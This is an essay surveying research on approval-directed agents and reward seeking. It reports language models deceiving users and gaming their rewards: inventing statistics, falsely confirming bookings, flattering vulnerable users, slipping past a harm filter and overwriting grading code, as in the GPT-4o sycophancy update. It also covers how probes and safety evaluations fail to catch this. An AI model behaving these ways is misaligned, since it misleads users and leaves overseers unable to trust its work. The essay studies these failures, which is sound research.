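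Turner once viewed approval-directed agents more favorably. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Turner (2019) reviewed a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behavior. Turner worried that Russell's approach required too many components to be right at once, and offered approval-directed agents as an example of something more robust. He argued that an agent that does what a predictor of approval recommends at each step is different from one that maximizes a signal, and that errors in the prediction "almost certainly don't produce a policy adversarial to human interests".

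Turner wrote the review himself. It is on his website with a later note that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now considers a misconception. In the discussion below the review, he called approval-based methods intriguing. He thought that only a very specific kind of policy pursues subgoals such as gaining control, and that maximization reliably produces such policies but almost nothing else does.

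One reader pointed out that the agent would still have to learn what it means for the overseer to consider something at length. Turner answered that failing to learn this would reduce performance rather than cause disaster. His answer is reasonable for an agent with a poor predictor and few options, which will often pick something useless. It is much less reasonable for an agent with a good predictor and an enormous number of options, which will usually find whatever the predictor gets most wrong. In 2022 Turner was mostly writing about the second situation, and his concession about small sets of actions preserves part of what he believed in 2019.

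A different objection from the same discussion applies even to weak searches. An approval-directed agent has an incentive to drop any good quality that does not earn approval from every user in every case. For example, an agent that concluded God isn't real would have reason to hide this from a user who would disapprove of learning it, or to pretend not to know. The objection resembles Cotra's story of the medieval Church. Long reflection would help only if it changed what the user wanted to hear.

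### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote the most thorough reply to Turner's 2022 essay. He thought the argument was important for anyone considering an AI system that explicitly searches a large space of plans. Turner concluded that people shouldn't build such systems, but Shah wanted to know what they should build instead and why it would be safer.

Shah argued that any useful AI system has to carry out strongly selected plans. The designer hopes that the selection favours good outcomes, and nearly every proposal relies on people to supply information about what is good. Value-child also depends on this, since his mother decides what to instill, and she might fail to instill the right values. Shah's example is "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.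 He never tries to fool anybody, but he pursues a slightly wrong value with all his ability.

Turner replied that an agent doesn't need perfect values. He thinks of a value as something that influences decisions in certain situations, not as a target the agent tries to hit exactly. People love their mothers for years without having an exactly correct version of love. If a diamond-loving agent lost one habit, such as adding more diamonds to a plan whenever this was easy, it would make that improvement less often but would still make diamonds. With a grader, however, one badly overrated plan can be enough to ruin the outcome, because the actor will find it.

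Shah answered that a missing habit isn't the main danger. During training, the agent might put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, and the overseer might reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The agent may then come to value pictures of diamonds. Or the overseer might reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which did lead to diamonds, and the agent might later cover the universe in clear quartz. In either case, the agent would use all its planning ability to pursue the wrong value. Shah added that a grader need not be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its remaining errors.

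The same thing could happen to the business-plan assistant. A developer who wants it to care about finding errors might train it with overseers who are impressed by long lists of objections. The assistant could then come to value raising objections, and would invent faults in a sound plan without thinking about ratings.

Turner's picture of ordinary planning suggested another defence, that a realistic agent considers two or three plans instead of all possible ones. Shah didn't think the small number made the agent safe, since something must have produced those plans. If they closely resembled plans people had already tried, the agent would be safer for a while, but eventually people would want new ones. If they came from some safe subset, he wanted to know what the subset was. If nothing had selected them strongly, the agent probably wasn't very capable. In best-of-n sampling, for example,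 an assistant might compare only eight drafts, but if training has already made most of them flattering, comparing so few doesn't help.

Shah also thought Turner had imagined a needlessly weak grader. A grader that sees only a finished plan, such as making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond, is easy to fool. A better one would also read the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history. It would refuse plans that made the agent much smarter without improving the grader too. Shah conceded that an agent with good values would not need anyone to inspect its reasoning after training. But its developers would need to inspect it during training, or they would end up rewarding the picture of diamonds.

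Another participant tried to separate two problems. The designer of any kind of agent may fail to produce the one they intended. A grader-optimizer has the further problem that it still wants to manipulate its grader even when everything goes to plan. Shah replied that if everything went to plan, the grader would be perfect and could not be manipulated. He challenged the participant to describe a disaster involving a grader-optimizer that Shah could not match with one involving an agent with instilled values.

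I find Shah's symmetry persuasive about the need for good oversight in either case, but it is not complete.

An agent that values objections will do harm where objections do harm, but sound plans will still sometimes get sound reviews. A grader-optimizer with a slightly flawed grader chooses plans where the grader's error is largest. How much this difference matters depends on how hard each agent searches, which neither man tried to measure.

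Shah saw one clear advantage in graders. Someone instilling a value must reward diamonds and not sapphires from the beginning, whereas a grader can be uncertain which is better and give its highest score to plans that help resolve the uncertainty. The other participant agreed that this was useful, but pointed out that people can instill a value without defining it precisely. Researchers have used human ratings to train an agent to do a backflip without defining a backflip, and this participant thought the trained agent was trying to do backflips rather than earn ratings.

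### Where the exchange ended

Turner and Shah both expected training on human approval to produce approval-shaped agents more often than approval-seekers. Shah thought it pretty likely that most AI systems in the near to medium term would have direct goals, such as making diamonds, even if their developers used methods like iterated amplification. Turner agreed, and wrote that people shouldn't design grader-optimizers and "thankfully" won't get them. Shah still wanted strong oversight to catch agents with subtly wrong values.

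Turner and Shah disagreed about what counts as a grader-optimizer. Turner's example of an agent that cares about diamonds was a short program that suggests changes to a plan, predicts the results, and keeps a change if the predicted number of diamonds goes up. Shah asked why this wasn't a grader-optimizer whose grader was the diamond count. Turner answered that it would become one if it scored each plan by the predicted output of its own diamond-counter. Shah replied that both programs choose plans by the output of some predictive model, and that whether either goes wrong depends on how well the model detects tricks.

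Turner's best answer was that agents with different training histories would think of different plans. An agent reinforced for getting a high number out of the diamond-counter would have learned a good deal about the counter, and would readily think of plans such as studying how it works. An agent reinforced for making diamonds would think about mines and factories. Shah accepted this, but observed that it made safety depend on what training had rewarded, which Turner's argument about motives had left out.

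Towards the end, Turner suggested they now agreed that his diamond program was not a grader-optimizer and that approval-directed agents were grader-optimizers for some idealized version of human approval. Shah did not accept this, saying he had no coherent concept that would sort the two designs this way. Under the nearest concept he had, Turner's program would not be a grader-optimizer, but he would need more detail to classify approval-directed agents.

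Turner also summarised how hard he thought each of them considered the two approaches. The entries for Shah are Turner's guesses.

| Task | Turner | Shah, according to Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Making an agent that aims at high evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Making an agent with the intended values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from the agent that aims at evaluations, once it exists | Extremely hard | Very hard |
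| Getting good results from the agent with the intended values, once it exists | Hard | Hard |

By this account, even Shah expected a finished grader-optimizer to cause more trouble. Turner thought they mainly disagreed about the top two rows, meaning how much harder it is to give an agent one kind of motive than the other. Elsewhere in the discussion, Shah said he was uncertain which kind of agent people should want to build.

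### When the overseer also approves the search

Christiano proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, which might answer Turner's argument. If this works, the argument's main premise is false, because the agent never carries out the search that would find the misjudged action.

Turner's own account of sensible planning is surprisingly close to Christiano's, because in both the agent avoids danger by judging a line of thought before following it. Turner thinks a reflective agent would not spend its next minute imagining someone who was trying to manipulate it, because it predicts that this would go badly. Christiano's agent would avoid the same thought because it predicts that its overseer would object.

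Approval-directed agents may still be maximizing. Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, quotes a commenter who accepts that the agent might avoid maximizing because its overseer disapproves of it. But the commenter argues that the design may reduce to something like maximizing, with the same problems, unless somebody specifies the mathematics the agent will use instead. In Christiano's scheme, the agent still makes each internal decision by choosing the option with the highest predicted approval.

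Turner's concession helps here. If the internal options are few and small, such as checking the courier's quote, adding up a column or asking the overseer a question, there is little room for one that fools anyone. A participant in a discussion of approval-directed agents similarly suggested making actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. So internal approval-direction probably escapes the argument when the agent works in small steps, but it doesn't when one internal step is to write a persuasive paragraph and choose the best version. Shah's question about where the options come from also remains. If a neural network suggests the next step, and training has taught it to suggest flattering ones, the overseer's approval of each step won't necessarily expose the pattern.

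In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) defends approval-directed agents on other grounds. He has never believed that iterated amplification would produce very powerful agents, so he tries to separate the idea of approval-direction from it. He starts from a 2018 analysis by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that wants a high output from its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, will edit the formula. An agent that judges this edit by its present formula will usually reject it. Demski saw a parallel with approval. An agent that wants a high rating from a person has reason to brainwash them, but if the person judges that plan beforehand, they will usually give it a low rating.

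This solves the problem of Monday's note in the business-plan example, since an overseer who understood the note's purpose would reject it. It doesn't fully answer Turner, though. He discussed Demski's point about utility functions in his essay and explained that he was not describing an agent that tampers with its grader. Evaluation-child already uses his present model of his mother to judge each plan, and he still looks for plans that exploit errors in the model.

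Byrnes's main evidence is that people sometimes behave like approval-directed agents without behaving like evaluation-child. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest, but he finds the idea unpleasant as soon as it occurs to him, because he imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes claims only that this pride weighs against the trick, not that it always stops him. He distinguishes this pride from planning to maximize future approval, since some people stick to such a self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when the people they care about most will despise them for it.

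If Byrnes is right about pride, a mind can use an imagined judge without working to outwit the judge. Alex might still outwit the judge by accident. Turner gives the example of a person who wants a golden laptop and tells themselves that buying it will help people by stimulating the economy. The person's desire for the laptop leads them to a justification that appeals to their desire to help people, and an excuse might get past the imagined Hugh in the same way.

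Turning this into a design raises two problems that Byrnes takes from Demski and leaves unsolved. A person cannot judge the billions or trillions of plans that an AI system would consider, so the system needs a learned imitation of the person, which may be wrong where it matters. The imitation will also be limited to the person's knowledge, so it can't judge an idea in physics that the person has never heard of. Byrnes also remarked that people can take pride in what a fictional or long-dead figure would approve of. A commenter asked what would correct an agent if that imagined approval drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was studying pride to learn how such a motive can work at all.

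## Manipulation learned without any aim to manipulate

Even if Turner and Shah are right that approval-shaped agents will be more common than approval-seekers, those agents could still mislead people. If a misleading review scores higher than an accurate one, training makes misleading reviews more common, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

### How training can find an overseer's weaknesses

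Christiano took up this problem in an essay about designing rewards. A capable agent may find actions that exploit flaws in its reward, so he wanted the overseer to inspect each action before anyone carried it out. Some actions might still fool the overseer or do harm during the inspection. He mainly hoped that the overseer would be smarter than the agent and could see some of its thinking. An overseer who saw the agent choose an attack could focus on defending against it.

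One reader replied that this doesn't help if the attack comes from the training process. The agent might be thinking about something unrelated to the overseer and happen to trigger a flaw in how the overseer evaluates answers. Its answer then gets a high reward, so training makes that line of thought more common. Nobody planned the attack, so the overseer has no hostile plan to notice.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the site of the research organisation FAR AI, similarly argues that the "adversary" that exploits an overseer may be nothing more than gradient descent. It adds that a system is more likely to exploit an overseer whose ratings supply its training signal.

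We can estimate how large the effect could be from the formula for the ideal policy under RLHF, in which a higher score multiplies an answer's odds. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, the assistant warns about the delivery cost in 98% of its reviews of the home-cooking plan. In the other 2%, it writes about the market research, never reaches the appendix, and praises the plan. If the penalty β is 1, the proud overseer's four-point preference for praise multiplies its odds by about 55, and 53% of reviews then praise the plan. If β is 2, 13% do. The formula does not include the assistant's reason for leaving out the delivery cost.

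Christiano's two conditions solve part of this problem. An overseer smart enough to check each review against the appendix would give the praise a 2, whatever the assistant had been thinking. Seeing the assistant's thoughts would add little, since they would be about market research. But being smarter than the agent isn't quite the right standard either, because the overseer must not be fooled by any answer that turns up in training. If one answer in 10,000 hits a blind spot, a run that rates a million answers will reward about 100 of them, even though the agent never looked for a blind spot.

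People can make the same mistake without any training process. A participant in the same discussion imagined someone defending a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. The defender tries many defences, and one happens to stop the detector from noticing attacks. Because the detector then reports no attacks, the defender uses more defences like that one.

Another participant agreed that the concern was real but was more hopeful. They suggested that the overseer could examine successive versions of the model, find where an attack began to develop, and retrain from just before that point. They expected training to be much less clever than the model it produced, and to change the model slowly enough for an overseer to keep up. The reader answered that a simple process with enough computing power might eventually find every weakness.

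Christiano suggested keeping the policy close to where it started, as the penalty β does. But he thought developers would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, because a competitive system would also need to search for highly rated actions after training, and that search would find any remaining weaknesses.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. In the reading task, the model was given a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

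The rewards had ordinary flaws. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63), and higher than the correlation between true correctness and people's verdicts (0.49).

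They then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work. The evaluators did not know which version of a model had produced an answer. Readers had three minutes for each question and programmers had ten, and both earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
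|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so almost all the extra approval was unearned. In the first case the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They had not reduced their effort, since the readers used their full three minutes with both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later one.

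For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The fault was therefore in the reward rather than the training method.

Not all of these wrong answers count as manipulation, if manipulation requires that the assistant could have found the flaw. The models had about 7 billion parameters, small even in 2024, and many of the questions were probably too hard for them. Arguments that include invented evidence are clearer cases. The original model also invented evidence, but it was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

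An approval-seeker would behave this way, but so would an agent with a habit of writing arguments that sound well supported. I think habit explains the programs better than approval-seeking does. No person rated them during training, and the reward depended only on the two easiest tests. The trained model's wrong programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

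The unreadable code was more likely a side effect of writing programs that handled simple inputs and little else than a way of hiding mistakes. The reward did not depend on readability, so no update could have favoured code for being hard to read. Wen and colleagues suggested that the models might have learned to predict and exploit people's tests, which would be closer to approval-seeking. Their results fit both explanations, because a program written only for simple inputs will pass simple tests whether or not the model had predicted them.

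Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A similar probe did little better than chance on the models from this experiment. These models may have had no internal state resembling deliberate sabotage, as the shaping view would predict. But a probe can also fail because it detects the wrong feature, so this result is weak evidence about motives. It is stronger evidence that a tool for catching deliberate deception may miss misleading answers that training produced by accident.

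### Learning which users to mislead

Unlike paid raters, who judge a model's answers on behalf of strangers, users judge answers to their own questions, and they often reveal a lot about themselves in asking. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, they collected the model's conversations, labelled the best- and worst-rated ones, and updated the model on those labels.

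Other language models played the users, in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use.
- In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that it had.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and a user who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the assistant more highly.
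- In political conversations, users liked agreement.

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and leaving out the risks of harmful choices. The method explored only through random variation in the model's answers. This counts against a reader's hopeful suggestion, in a comment on Turner's essay, that an honest agent never receives a reward for deceit because it avoids trying it. The model didn't need to try anything elaborate, because slightly more encouraging answers got better ratings and each round moved it a little further in that direction.

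Williams and colleagues built these weaknesses into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how common they are among real people. They accepted that the set-up for advice was unrealistic, but argued that a weakness doesn't have to be common for a model to learn to exploit it. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and good advice to the others.

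The model could tell the two groups apart because their descriptions differed. The vulnerable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the assistant. If the model had encouraged every user, it would have pleased two in every 100 and displeased the other 98, so training would not have favored that policy. A model that can tell the groups apart avoids displeasing the 98. According to Williams and colleagues, the exact difference between the descriptions did not matter, and the result held even when the model was not told that the vulnerable users were gullible.

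The selection argument predicts a policy of pleasing each user in whatever way works. But the model could instead have learned to respond to signs of dependence with encouragement, without ever considering a rating. Both policies would score the same on the users in the experiment.

The model's written reasoning gives some evidence about which it was. Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private scratchpad before it answered. They had not used one in training, so no update had directly shaped what the model wrote there. The model almost always justified harmful answers by claiming they were good for the user, even in invented cases where this was very hard to argue. It sometimes misread the user's situation to make the argument work. It was quite often willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. It rarely gave a harmful motive without mentioning their well-being.

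We would expect an approval-seeker that wrote down its reasons honestly to mention ratings or the user's reaction. A model that wrote mostly about well-being looks more like an approval-shaped agent whose concern for people was distorted to fit the behaviour that scored well. Williams and colleagues called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but they drew no firm conclusion about the model's intentions because written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches an answer.

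The scratchpad also suggests that manipulation without a desire for approval can be deliberate, since some of these models planned to deceive people for a reason other than approval. Christiano's second condition, that the overseer can see the agent's thinking, would have helped. An overseer who read the scratchpad would have seen a plan to mislead a vulnerable user, though with a kind explanation.

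Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. One was to mix in data from ordinary safety training, which did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total. The added data improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer on those tests than it was.

The other was to have GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations from the training data before each update. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting it produced a subtler kind. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This switch did not require the model to understand the filter or intend to evade it, because training reinforced whichever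 highly rated conversations the filter did not remove.

Similar results appeared with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training over as many as 10 steps of conversation did not increase the harm beyond what one or two steps produced, but the researchers thought their method was too unstable at that length for them to learn much from this. Farquhar and colleagues' loan agent, which hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, is another example of an agent learning behavior that a monitor did not cover.

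### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most public case involved real users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

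OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the new signal while keeping the other changes, so the ratings probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

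Approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, none of them tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update in a trial liked it. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. A model that pleases people too much will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether it pleases people, so the trial shared the training signal's fault and could not correct it.

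OpenAI's account is as consistent with a model that has a stronger habit of agreeing as with one that seeks approval. OpenAI also reported that in some cases the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT use information from a user's past conversations, made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory gives a model more information about the person it is talking to, and such information allowed the model in the therapy experiment to treat two groups of users differently. The update was less selective than that model, and flattered people widely enough that users and OpenAI noticed within days. They might have taken much longer if it had flattered only 2% of users.

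The 2026 re-examination of preference data found that human ratings do not always push models in this direction. Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much a model learns earlier from human-written text. In the political setting, Williams and colleagues found that the model already agreed with users a good deal before they trained it on feedback, and that the training strengthened this tendency.

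### Where the two views part

All the results in these cases fit both the selection argument and Turner's view. On either view, we should expect a model to learn to give misleading answers if the overseer rewards them. The two views differ more on how far this behaviour will spread to situations that training did not cover.

Suppose the assistant has learned from many proud founders to praise their business plans. The founder of the home-cooking company sends it the plan with a proud covering letter, but this time an investor who has read the appendix will rate the review. An assistant that praises such plans out of habit will praise this one because of the letter. An approval-seeker will warn about the delivery cost because it expects the investor to reward a warning, so it gives the more honest review here.

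Suppose a new overseer has a weakness that no earlier overseer had, such as trusting any figure with a decimal point. The approval-seeker can exploit this as soon as it notices, for instance by reporting the false profit as 9.00 dollars a box. The assistant with the habit has no reason to do so, unless further training happens to reward it. A developer dealing with habits can look for the places where ratings were wrong and retrain the model there, but one dealing with an approval-seeker has to worry about every weakness the overseer has, including those that never affected a rating.

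The experiments provide less evidence about this difference than about whether manipulation appears at all. In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators' simple tests closely resembled the ones that supplied the reward, so success with the evaluators required little generalization. Williams and colleagues reported that harmful behaviour consistently spread to other topics within a setting, and often to other settings. Their filtering experiments also suggest some spread, since models in the therapy and political settings learned to behave harmfully after filtering left mostly borderline conversations to train on. Yet the same training often left scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. This suggests a habit tied to particular cues, but an approval-seeker that had learned to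 expect rewards for flattery only from certain users would also behave normally on those tests.

Habits can also be broad. Training might produce an assistant that wants people to feel good about its answers and gives no thought to ratings. It would be approval-shaped, because it would want people to feel good even where nobody could rate it. It would still flatter unfamiliar overseers and look for new ways to reassure them, so most users would struggle to tell it from an approval-seeker. The two would behave differently when a person's comfort conflicts with the rating, for example if the investor gave high marks to reviews that upset the founder.

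## How a language model's prior knowledge of reward changes what training teaches

Whether training produces an approval-seeker or an assistant with some other broad motive depends partly on what the model could already think about when training began. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent has no thoughts about reward early in training, so the updates cannot strengthen such thoughts. He reasoned that reward could become the agent's main aim only if the agent started pursuing it before it had learned to care about other things. He expected AI systems to develop in a similar order to people, who value their friends and hobbies long before they hear that the brain has a reward system.

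Language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts, because their training text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, arguments about AI systems that cheat, and plenty of advice on pleasing a boss. In 2025 Turner withdrew his 2022 argument, explaining that he had mostly pictured a robot that somebody rewards by pressing a button, and had not realised that a language model starts reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is.

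### Why the concession matters on Turner's own theory

Suppose in one review out of 1,000, the business-plan assistant thinks "this founder will mark me down if I mention delivery" and praises the plan. The proud overseer gives the review an 8, and on Turner's theory the update strengthens the thought along with the praise. A robot that had never heard of ratings couldn't have had that thought.

The concession also weakens Turner's blue room argument that a robot was as likely to become obsessed with blue walls as with reward. A language model's pretraining data contains many descriptions of AI systems that pursue reward and hardly any of systems that pursue blue walls, so the two thoughts are no longer equally likely when training on reward begins.

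Turner gave two further reasons for considering reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. First, models may learn from their training data that smart AI systems always try to get reward, and may behave that way once they believe they are smart AI systems. Second, language models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling or training it to.

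He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, somebody would have to show a system that, across varied tasks, chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, and that also tries to influence the reward signal. He also predicts that any such result would depend on what the model has read about badly behaved AI. To disprove that, somebody would also have to show that it doesn't, for instance by getting the same result with a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

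*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, notes that versions of several leading models, saved partway through training, reasoned about what their grader wanted without special prompting. A grader here is an automated process that scores the model's answers. This finding doesn't show how much of the habit came from the text the models were trained on and how much from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning.

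### When one motive works on many tasks

The effect of a small share of such thoughts depends on whether training makes it grow. In the earlier toy calculation, an agent's starting share determined almost the entire outcome. That calculation had only one kind of task, and honest help never got better at it. A toy model from 2026 drops both restrictions.

The model sorts an agent's answers into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. On any one task, the average reward is

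$$J = p\,S + (1-p)\,L$$

where p is the share of answers with reward-seeking reasoning, S is the average reward of those answers, and L is the average reward of the others. The author calls L the local skill, because it consists of habits that work on one task and may not help with others. Training increases p whenever S is greater than L. But it also improves the local skill, and once that has caught up, nothing pushes p higher. On a single task, reward-seeking can therefore start with an advantage and still remain rare.

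Adding tasks changes how reward-seeking competes with local skill, because what an agent learns on one task may carry over to others. In the main example, the author assumes that reward-seeking reasoning transfers well and that local skill hardly transfers. This is plausible for some skills. Asking "what does this person want to see?" helps with a business plan, a poem or a computer program, but the habit of looking for a courier's quote helps mainly with business plans. Each new task then strengthens reward-seeking further, while each local skill has to improve separately. Above a certain number of tasks, which the author calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking ends up common. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks this takes.

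A simplified version with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose reward-seeking always earns the full reward of 1, and local skill starts at 0.5 on every task. Every task gets the same amount of training, however many there are. Let z be the logit of p, y the logit of L, and N the number of tasks. Then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = N\,p(1-p)(1-L), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

N appears only in the equation for reward-seeking, because all the tasks train the same z while each task has its own y. The table gives the number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to appear in half of all answers by the time local skill reaches 0.95.

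| Share of answers with reward-seeking reasoning at the start | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 259 |
| 1% | 27 |
| 10% | 3 |

If reading about reward raises the starting share from 0.1% to 1%, the number of tasks needed falls to about a tenth. The effect Turner concedes could therefore make a large difference for developers who train one model on hundreds of kinds of task.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. If local habits also transferred between tasks, even at a tenth of full strength, an agent that started at 0.1% or 1% would not reach the halfway mark in time, even with unlimited tasks. An agent that started at 10% would need four tasks. A reader of the original model pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of checking sources and telling people about problems they have missed.

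The author also simulated up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and similarity, with more transfer between similar tasks. Reward-seeking still became more common as the number of tasks grew, provided that it earned more on average and transferred no worse than local skill. The author warned that several assumptions were unrealistic. For instance, the model keeps the two kinds of skill separate, but an assistant seeking a high rating from a careful overseer also needs local skills such as checking figures. Letting reward-seeking answers benefit from local skill would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. One reader suspected the opposite, that a motive relying only on each task's own skills would not be learned at all. The author proposed measuring these quantities in experiments on small trained models, but for now the numbers are assumptions.

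Under this model, an agent that wants reward only as a means to something else is also a reward-seeker. The model therefore covers both Cotra's Alex and an approval-seeker, so we can't use it to determine which of them training favours.

### Documents that describe reward hacking

Researchers can change what a model has read and then see what effect the same training has on it. Most of these experiments study reward hacking, which includes both reward tampering and specification gaming. Specification gaming means getting a high score with an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. Turner thinks nearly all the hacking observed in language models is specification gaming, which a model can do without caring about reward. Most of the experiments also reward models with tests or automatic scores, not human approval, so they are evidence about approval only by analogy.

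For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had a language model write two large collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. One described a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other a world in which it never does. Neither contained an example of a hack. The researchers trained several pretrained models further on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a very positive review of a phone with known faults. They also checked the models' private reasoning for mentions of maximising reward.

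| Documents | Hacking, largest model in the series | Reward-seeking reasoning, same model | Hacking, Haiku model | Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude often hacks | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude never hacks | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Documents saying that Claude hacks roughly doubled the rate of hacking in both models, although one other model in the series didn't change. More surprisingly, documents saying that Claude never hacks reduced hacking but made the largest model reason about reward more often (bottom row). Some of those documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, and the model apparently picked up the interest in reward along with the good behaviour. An overseer who looked only at the answers would have seen the improvement but missed the increased reasoning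 about reward.

Further training weakened these effects. Hu and colleagues tried several methods, including reinforcement learning with rewards from a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model), which is the closest the experiments on documents come to training on human approval. The most serious hack, overwriting the function that graded the model's code, was already rare and practically disappeared. But smaller differences in hacking and some differences in sycophancy on political questions remained after reinforcement learning with the preference model.

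In another experiment, the researchers first trained the models to be helpful, which left hardly any reward-seeking reasoning. They then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded hacking. Every model hacked more afterwards, but those previously trained on text about Claude hacking reasoned about reward substantially more than the rest. That text had affected what they learned from the reward, even though its effect on their behaviour had seemed to be gone. Hu and colleagues presented this work as preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally encounter.

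### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Developers can also change the instructions a model sees while it trains. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that all cheated on the tests. Some training prompts asked for the cheat, and the researchers removed that request afterwards. Models trained with the request cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained without it. Two of the four requests left the model better than it was before any training, while instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

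A likely explanation is that a model that already knows how to follow instructions can produce the cheating examples by following the request to cheat, so training changes little about how it behaves without that request. If nothing in the prompt calls for cheating, training has to make the model more inclined to cheat in general.

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models on a task with a loophole and included a sentence pointing to it in the training prompts. The models exploited the loophole almost every time during training but almost never once the sentence was removed, so a rater who saw only the training runs would have overestimated how often they cheat without it.

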